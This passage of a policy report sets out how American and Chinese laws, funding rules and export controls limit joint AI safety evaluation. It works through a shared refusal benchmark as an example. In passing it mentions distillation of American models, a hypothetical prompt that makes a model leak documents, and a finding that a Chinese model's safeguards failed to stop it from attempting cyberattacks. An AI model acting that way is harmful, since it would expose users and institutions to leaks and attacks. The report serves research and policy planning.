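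Tsinghua may be the next addition to the Pentagon's list of PLA-linked institutions. In October Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to add it and dozens of other Chinese universities, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited Reuters. The committee's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026) announced that his request also covered programmes that recruit foreign talent. Adding Tsinghua would affect the centre of China's AI safety community, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and CnAISDA.

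The exact reach of the ban is not entirely clear. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary for leading research universities, describes the relevant clause of the latest defence act as restricting funding when an *individual* receives support from a listed institution. That is narrower than a ban on all collaboration, and researchers have to read the terms of their grant.

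Enforcement has become much stricter. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). It did not name the universities publicly (Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*). By 19 October they had ended more than 80 collaborations. A university that might lose all its Pentagon money has a clear reason to cancel a project that looks doubtful, even if it is harmless.

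Congress has considered going further. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, Moolenaar (2025) proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal research awards to scientists who were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or had collaborators who were. According to the American Institute of Physics, universities objected to how broadly the bill defined that term, and negotiators left the bill out of the final defence act for fiscal 2026.

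Moolenaar now backs the SIRA Act, which would stop federal research money from supporting collaborations with organisations on the government's restricted lists. The obvious way to enact it is to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In early December the Senate was considering whether to attach the defence bill to a temporary spending measure.

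The widest restriction would come from a rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 (OMB 2026). It would stop recipients of any federal grant from using the money to collaborate with "covered" foreign countries and entities. The rule is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China unless Congress approves. The proposed ban would cover travel, technical assistance and shared overheads as well as research. An agency head could allow an exception after finding that the project was in the national interest and posed no security risk.

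According to the law firm Dorsey, covered countries include foreign adversaries, and covered entities include those they own or control. Most Chinese universities belong to the state, so on a plain reading the ban would cover nearly all of them. APS's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule* (2026) warned that the ban would also apply to sharing data. The rule would not apply to money from other sources, so a private foundation could still pay for the work.

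The proposal drew nearly 500,000 comments, most of them apparently opposed, and Congress has blocked OMB from finishing it until 11 December 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* reported that members of both parties supported extending the block but negotiations were still open. The National Science Foundation has removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested only on the OMB proposal, while other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into theirs, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*.

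Disclosure rules apply whatever happens to the ban. Applicants for federal grants have to list their foreign posts and support, including in-kind support such as a student paid by a foreign university. A 2022 law excludes members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal awards. Universities must also report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. In July 2026 CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reported that the State Department was cracking down on universities that took money from organisations on government watch lists. Biology projects also face the funding limits introduced by the May 2025 order.

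### Visas and the science agreement

A 2020 presidential proclamation may prevent a Chinese partner from visiting the United States. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The government does not publish a full list of those institutions, so applicants may learn that they are barred only when a consular officer refuses the visa.

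The two governments signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024 for five years. The American side limited the renewed agreement to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It mainly covers work between government agencies, and it does not require permission for, or protect, a university project on AI evaluation.

### What the AI companies forbid

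American AI companies also impose their own restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already kept its models out of China, extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half Chinese-owned. This stopped Chinese companies from getting access through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore.

The companies are particularly worried about *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. By May 2026 three major American developers had reported such attacks, according to CSIS. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

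Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

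This dispute makes safety testing with a Chinese partner harder to arrange, because testing and distillation both involve sending a model thousands of prompts and storing the answers. An American company that sees a Chinese laboratory doing this has no simple way to tell which it is, so in a joint project the company would have to take the laboratory's word that it was only testing.

### A shared benchmark, step by step

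Suppose an American university and a Chinese university plan an open benchmark of 1,000 questions to test whether models refuse the same harmful requests in English and Chinese. The Chinese university is not on any American restricted-party list, and a private foundation is funding the project.

The compliance office checks the names of the university, the laboratory and the scientists, and asks who else funds them. It decides the subject is harmless. The American professor will have to list the project on future federal grant applications.

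The two teams can then design the test, exchange drafts and write the paper without a licence, because they intend to publish everything. A Chinese doctoral student who gets a visa can work on the same material at the American laboratory under the same exemption.

When the teams keep 200 questions secret so that developers can't train on them, the exemption no longer clearly covers those questions, because nobody intends to publish them. Ordinary questions about refusals fall into the lowest category of control and rarely need a licence for an unlisted Chinese university, but questions containing working attack code might need one. The teams could stay closer to the exemption by publishing the 200 questions after each round and writing new ones.

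Next they choose the models. Both teams can download open-weight models such as Qwen and test them separately. The American team can test a closed American model through its own account and send its partner the scores, but sharing the account would break the company's terms. It should also think before sending all the model's answers, because a file of 100,000 full responses would be as useful for training a competing model as for checking the scoring.

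Even running Qwen on American chips requires some legal care. According to Cui, the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 guidance of possible consequences for using American chips to train or run Chinese models. The officials surely didn't have a small academic test in mind, but a cautious lawyer would want to read the guidance.

If the partner were on the Entity List, much of this would change.

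| Activity | Partner on no list | Partner on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test and writing the paper | No licence if everything is for publication | The same, though many universities would refuse |
| Sharing the secret questions | Usually no licence if they are harmless | Licence probably needed |
| Testing a published open-weight model | No licence | No licence |
| Lending a computer for the tests | Depends on the chips | Licence needed, probably refused |
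| Giving access to an unreleased American model | Company's consent, and perhaps a licence | Very unlikely on either count |

A place on the Section 1286 list would force anyone on the American team with Pentagon funding to leave the project or risk losing the grant, though the export rules would stay the same. If OMB completed its rule, the team would also need an exception from the agency to use any other federal money. The foundation could still fund the project as long as the university kept federally funded staff time, travel and overheads out of it.

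Joint work on an open benchmark is therefore still legal in most forms, even with some listed partners. American law and company policy place the tightest restrictions on what a Chinese developer would value most, such as access to unreleased models.

### What the crackdown has cost

The best evidence on the downsides comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese posts or grants rather than stolen secrets, and several failed.

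Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent intended to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The same group also tracked the affiliations listed on scientists' papers and found that more than 1,400 Chinese scientists trained in the United States had swapped an American affiliation for a Chinese one in 2021, about a fifth more than the year before. The pandemic probably accounts for some of these moves.

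In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnic Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Both groups turned to other English-speaking countries. Most of that period came before the China Initiative, so the finding reflects the general worsening of relations.

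In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the campaign with others who had not. After 2018, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell relative to the second's. The decline was greatest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. Chinese scientists evidently gained something from these partnerships that they could not replace by reading. Americans still dominated AI safety in the citation data up to 2023, though Chinese laboratories have improved a great deal since the years that the study covers.

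American science also suffered. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examined the separate investigations that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues from other foreign countries, and the drop was larger in citations than in the number of papers.

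None of these studies measures what the campaign protected. If it prevented a serious theft, that benefit would appear in none of the data.

### What Washington learns from contact

The United States also learns what China can do through contact with Chinese scientists. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue on AI a matter of "self-preservation", as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chu argued that officials learn from it where China is heading and what has gone well or badly.

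University groups made a similar argument against the SAFE Research Act. According to AIP, they told Congress that collaborations reveal the critical technologies in which China and others are already "leapfrogging the United States". The Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson said in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) that Chinese laboratories lead the world in many aspects of making and studying quantum materials, and that he needs to know the details of their experiments. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in this conclusion, but Kivelson was describing his own work.

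In AI safety, the same reasoning would favour projects that let Americans see how Chinese laboratories test their models. An American team would learn which dangers its partners look for and how carefully they record failures, information that officials could not get from a published score. Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, suggests that Washington go further and consider including China in shared defences for critical infrastructure, because attacks by advanced models threaten both countries.

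Chu also said that contact helps Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. This intelligence argument may persuade a sceptical congressman, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to keep scientists at home.

### More room in Britain and Singapore

British rules leave more to the judgement of universities. Many foreign postgraduates and researchers, including Chinese ones, need security clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme to study certain sensitive subjects. A government team helps universities assess partners. Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, and ministers can block the transfer of sensitive technology. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. But Britain has no equivalent of the Section 1286 list, and a benchmark meant for publication would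 probably face few legal obstacles.

Singapore also controls exports of strategic technology, but it has no broad policy of separating its science from China's. It has brought American and Chinese researchers together to write the Singapore Consensus, and Chinese scientists who can't get an American visa can usually go there.

American rules can still apply to a project abroad. A British or Singaporean institute may need an American licence to pass American software or advanced chips to a listed Chinese partner. A company such as Anthropic can also withdraw access to its models wherever the customer is. An institute that wants to avoid these restrictions would do best to build the project on open-weight models and its own code.

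## Chinese security objections and the rules that follow from them

Even if a joint project avoids most American restrictions, the Chinese partner must still follow Beijing's rules. Like their American counterparts, Chinese officials worry that a rival will learn too much from joint work. In October 2026 they proposed broad export controls on AI, in addition to older laws on data, secrets, espionage and foreign money.

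### Why a Chinese official might refuse

Evaluators look for weaknesses, and the Chinese state uses some of the models that foreigners would test. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that government offices, financial institutions and the armed forces can run open-weight models offline on classified data, and that no foreign supplier can cut them off. At a roundtable held by a court in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". If a joint team found a prompt that made such a model leak documents, the developer could fix its next version, but every copy already inside a ministry would stay exposed until someone replaced it. The American members of the team could also tell their own government first.

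A partner may also learn what hardware the developer has. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Disclosing national figures like these does little harm, but Washington could use a single company's figures to identify which supplier to cut off.

Joint results could also help foreign politicians who want to ban Chinese models. Cheung and Wang write that by July the debate in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) notes that an American and British government analysis had found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official might not want a similar finding to have Chinese co-authors, because it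 would be harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

Officials also fear losing people, since a young scientist who learns elicitation in London may get a job offer there. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were investigating Manus, a start-up connected to Meta, over possible export-control violations in its efforts to leave the country. The case suggests that Beijing treats departing know-how as a security problem, though it involved a company rather than a visiting student. The fear is probably weaker for academics than it once was, since the American crackdown has sent many Chinese scientists home.

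Chinese objections also concern fairness. The trade scholar Cui Fan complained that certain countries restrict Chinese research while forcing China to transfer technology. He argued that export rules keep advanced Chinese technology from being "cherry-picked", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). His complaint fits joint evaluation fairly well, because an American university could ask to see a Chinese laboratory's unpublished tests while being unable to offer chips or an unreleased American model in return.

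These objections are strong for unreleased models, the guardrails on a company's servers and anything that reveals its hardware, but much weaker for published weights, which foreigners already test without asking permission. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that releasing the weights of the largest models changes little for national security, because few people have the computing power to run them at a threatening scale and the United States has stronger models anyway. Zhipu profits from open release, so its engineer is not neutral, but the point about computing power is sound. Without Chinese cooperation, foreigners could still publish a critical report on a published model, but no Chinese scientist would have checked the method.

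### What officials discussed in the summer

The new controls came from several months of discussion, and some accounts from the summer describe ideas that do not appear in the published draft. At the court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file a notice before releasing basic open-source technology, undergo a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle keep the technology most important to national security closed.

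Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had met AI companies to discuss export limits on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the report also mentioned the ideas of making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law and restricting funding for AI start-ups. The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) says the Financial Times reported on 21 July that regulators were considering tighter controls, which would also cover semiconductor technology and key training data. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* pointed out that there were only reported meetings and a scholar's proposal at that stage.

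### The October announcement

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The public had until 15 November to comment, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

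The same announcement ordered exporters to register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad. According to the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, this requirement took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. The new bans and licences are still in draft, and the existing catalogue continues to apply. Since 2020 it has restricted some AI, such as technology for personalised recommendations.

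The table shows how the draft would treat the items that matter most for research. Its sources are Global Times, the ministry's explanation in Xinhua, and Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*.

| What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban |
| Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Ban |
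| Agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Ban |
| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities | Licence |
| AI-assisted searches for software flaws | Licence |
| Open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | No control |
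| Use of a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface (API) | No control |

The test for *weights* is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a very large Chinese model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but letting the customer send it questions over the internet would not. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, so the licence requirement would cover models that foreigners already want.

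The official explanations do not list training data separately. The proposed ban covers the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, which is narrower than the control on key training data that officials reportedly considered in July. A developer could still break other laws by sending the data itself abroad.

The list also covers know-how, including methods of training large models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). China's regulations on technology trade treat transfers through sales, investment, or economic and technical cooperation as exports. An engineer who explains a listed training method to a partner in London may therefore be exporting it, even without sending any files.

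The draft treats published research slightly differently from American law. American law exempts results that scientists *intend* to publish, whereas the exemption the Commerce Ministry described covers technology that is *already* public. A joint team working on a listed technology could therefore be exempt on the American side while still drafting its paper, but its Chinese members would need a licence, perhaps an automatic one, until the paper came out. Most work on refusals or test reliability involves no listed technology, so the difference would not matter there.

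The draft explicitly gives joint research favourable treatment, which is its most encouraging part for a Western institute. The ministry said that exporters using an automatic licence could in most cases send the technology as soon as they filed. It is less clear which projects would qualify. The phrase "using foreign resources" fits a project that runs on a British computing cluster, but an official might decide that it doesn't cover a British team asking to inspect Chinese models.

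Open-weight releases have continued under the interim rule. On 22 October, six days after registration became mandatory, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it. 财联社 reported that MiniMax's filing covered some recent and some forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. Headlines such as AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this an approval, but the interim rule requires only registration. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models before the rule.

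Yuyuan Tantian presented the catalogue as a way to draw boundaries rather than block exports, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that smaller companies had previously had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and had often been cautious. Clearer rules could therefore make some cooperation easier. But The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) has a point that Beijing is showing it can shut off the outflow. Officials who now grant licences automatically could later start reviewing each application.

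The draft keeps the tiers discussed in May, with bans on core technology and licences for other important technology. The limits on start-up funding and the new offence for leaks do not appear in the ministry's published explanations. According to FDD, China also introduced regulations in June, separate from the catalogue, that restrict outbound investment and expand export controls.

### Data, state secrets and espionage

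A project that uses no technology in the catalogue may still need permission to send data abroad. The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, gives special protection to "important data", which could harm national security, the economy or public health if leaked. An organisation must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before exporting such data.

Rules from March 2024 made this easier for researchers. An organisation no longer has to treat data as important for this assessment unless a regulator has told it to or has listed the data publicly. Data from academic cooperation can also leave China without a special filing if it contains no important data or personal information. A set of invented test questions should therefore cause little trouble.

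Records of real conversations are harder to share abroad, because users tell chatbots about their health, work and families. Most organisations can send ordinary personal details of up to 100,000 people abroad in a year without a special filing, but sending sensitive details of even one person normally requires at least a standard contract or certification. A developer studying misuse with foreign colleagues would do better to share invented examples, or to analyse the records in China and share only the totals.

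The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that could do some harm if it got out but is not a state secret. A cautious manager at a state laboratory could easily put unpublished evaluation results in that category. Staff who handle classified material need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave the job.

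The Counter-Espionage Law is vaguer and more frightening. Since July 2023 it has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", as well as state secrets and intelligence. An unpublished list of flaws in a model that ministries use could plausibly fall under it. The Ministry of State Security warns researchers on WeChat that foreign spies may pose as academic partners. Foreigners have reason to be nervous too. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage, and the authorities have disclosed little about what he did.

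None of these laws bans joint evaluation, but their vague wording makes institutions more cautious than the laws require. In spring 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut many foreign subscribers off from dissertations and other material, citing the rules on data exports. A university that is unsure whether a test result is sensitive has little to gain by sending it abroad and risking a violation.

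### Foreign money and foreign travel

Grants from American foundations can be hard to arrange in China. A law in force since 2017 requires foreign non-profit organisations to have either a registered office in mainland China or a Chinese partner that files a "temporary activity" with the police. The partner must normally file at least 15 days beforehand, and the activity may last at most a year. Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept funding from a foreign non-profit that has neither.

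Only state bodies, public institutions and social organisations can partner on a temporary activity, so a public university qualifies but a private company such as DeepSeek does not. The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities to other regulations, so an American university can work with Tsinghua without registering as a non-profit. The easiest arrangement is for the foundation to pay the foreign team while the Chinese team uses its own money, but without a grant, the Chinese team would have less financial incentive to do joint research.

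The travel limits are less certain because most of the evidence comes from press reports of informal instructions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid non-urgent trips to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

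No ministry has published such an instruction, and it is unclear how many people the informal limits cover or whether they have changed since. Published law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they think the trip could endanger national security. Chinese scientists nevertheless joined the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026 and the Singapore meeting in May, so the limits evidently allow senior academics to travel. An engineer who trains DeepSeek's next model might not be allowed to do the same.

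### The shared benchmark from the Chinese side

A Chinese university could fairly easily join work on the 1,000-question benchmark of refusals in English and Chinese. Its international office would approve the agreement, and a secrecy review would cover what the team planned to share. The questions contain no personal information, and Qwen's weights are already public, so the Commerce Ministry should have no reason to require a licence.

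The 200 secret questions would not be a problem under the draft catalogue if they only tested refusals. If some contained working attack code or a new way of finding software flaws, the university would have to ask whether it was exporting listed technology. A professor who wanted to visit the American team would need their employer's permission as well as a visa.

A state-backed laboratory would face the same checks and would probably also need agreement from the government body that oversees it. It might also have to decide whether its results were work secrets. If the laboratory wanted to include its own unreleased model, the teams could reduce the risk by letting the Americans query the model remotely without receiving its weights.

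A private developer has to consult fewer officials about a published benchmark, but it risks more by sharing anything else. If the final rules follow the ministry's explanation, it could give a foreign evaluator API access to an unreleased model without a technology-export licence. But Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to unreleased models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), so a sensible company would ask the ministry first.

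The table sets out the approvals each partner would probably need.

| Step | University | State-backed laboratory | Private developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the project | University leadership and a secrecy review | The same, and probably the government body above it | Company management |
| Accepting a foreign foundation's money | Police filing, or a grant through the foundation's office in China | The same | A grant through the foundation's office in China |
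| Sending harmless test questions abroad | No special approval | None unless they are work secrets | No special approval |
| Giving remote access to an unreleased model | Rarely applies | No export licence, but probably approval from above | No export licence, but informal consent seems wise |
| Sending the weights of a listed model abroad | Rarely applies | Registration now, a licence under the draft | The same |
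| Sending real users' conversations abroad | Depends on the number of people and how sensitive the details are | The same | The same, and likely to be the hardest step |

### Xi's endorsement of openness

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". A scientist proposing a foreign project could quote that line to a dean who is worried about approving it. But Xi's next point was about security and controllability, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

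The October announcement was an attempt at such a balance. In explaining the new controls, the Commerce Ministry called for international dialogue and cooperation on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it, so it is hard to argue that Beijing opposes cooperation in principle. But the openness that Xi praised mostly involves giving away finished models, while joint evaluation may require a developer to show foreigners an unfinished or unsafe one.

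The ministry also promised extra help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July to give developing countries better access to AI. Cheung and Wang report that Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects countries that adopt Chinese open-weight models to accept Chinese technical standards too. A joint project on evaluation standards might appeal to officials because it could also spread Chinese standards, and the draft promises easier exports for work on international standards.

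Beijing might end this openness after a serious accident. Webster expects it to curb open releases only if it sees a security risk that it can't reduce and that outweighs the benefits. Because Chinese models trail American ones by some months, Chinese officials may also expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to react. A joint project that found such a danger could prompt Beijing to tighten the rules.

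### Whose limits are tighter

The two governments restrict different parts of joint research. The table compares their restrictions on a project between a Chinese partner and an American university, assuming that China adopts its catalogue as drafted.

| Project | Main Chinese limit | Main American limit | Tighter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark on published models | Secrecy review and foreign-funding rules | Conditions on federal grants | Washington |
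| Harmless but secret test questions | Few, unless a state body calls them work secrets | Probably a licence if the partner is on the Entity List | Washington |
| Data filtering practised on a harmless subject | Few | Funding rules, and export rules on lending advanced chips | Washington |
| Tests of an unreleased Chinese model | Official consent, and a licence if listed weights leave China | Mainly funding rules | Beijing |
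| Tests of an unreleased American model | Few | Company consent and perhaps a licence | Washington |
| Eliciting cyberattack abilities | A ban or licence, depending on the technique | Export rules and official secrecy | Neither would readily allow it |
| Research on real Chinese users' conversations | Data and privacy law | Mainly funding rules | Beijing |
| Visits to the United States by university scientists | Employer's permission | Visa refusals over military links | Washington |
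| Visits to the United States by leading company engineers | Reported informal travel limits | Visas | Probably Beijing |

Washington is stricter than Beijing about ordinary academic work, largely because American universities depend on federal money and fear losing it. Beijing is stricter about access to Chinese developers, including their staff, their users' data and their unfinished models. Foreign researchers can't get any of these by downloading open weights.

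The comparison could change quickly. Washington already restricts academic projects more than Beijing does, and the White House budget office's proposed ban on grant-funded collaboration would make that gap much larger. A strict final catalogue would make Beijing's controls on developers harder to satisfy. American rules are mostly public, so a lawyer can usually estimate what they allow. A Chinese university may have to guess how an official will interpret "national interests", and a private developer may receive its instructions by telephone.

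Most of the American rules would not apply to a British institute unless the project uses American chips, software or closed models. Beijing would then have the tighter limits on nearly everything except visits from Chinese researchers who need British security clearance. Before hiring anyone, the institute should ask its Chinese partner to check with the Commerce Ministry whether the project would qualify as joint research using foreign resources.
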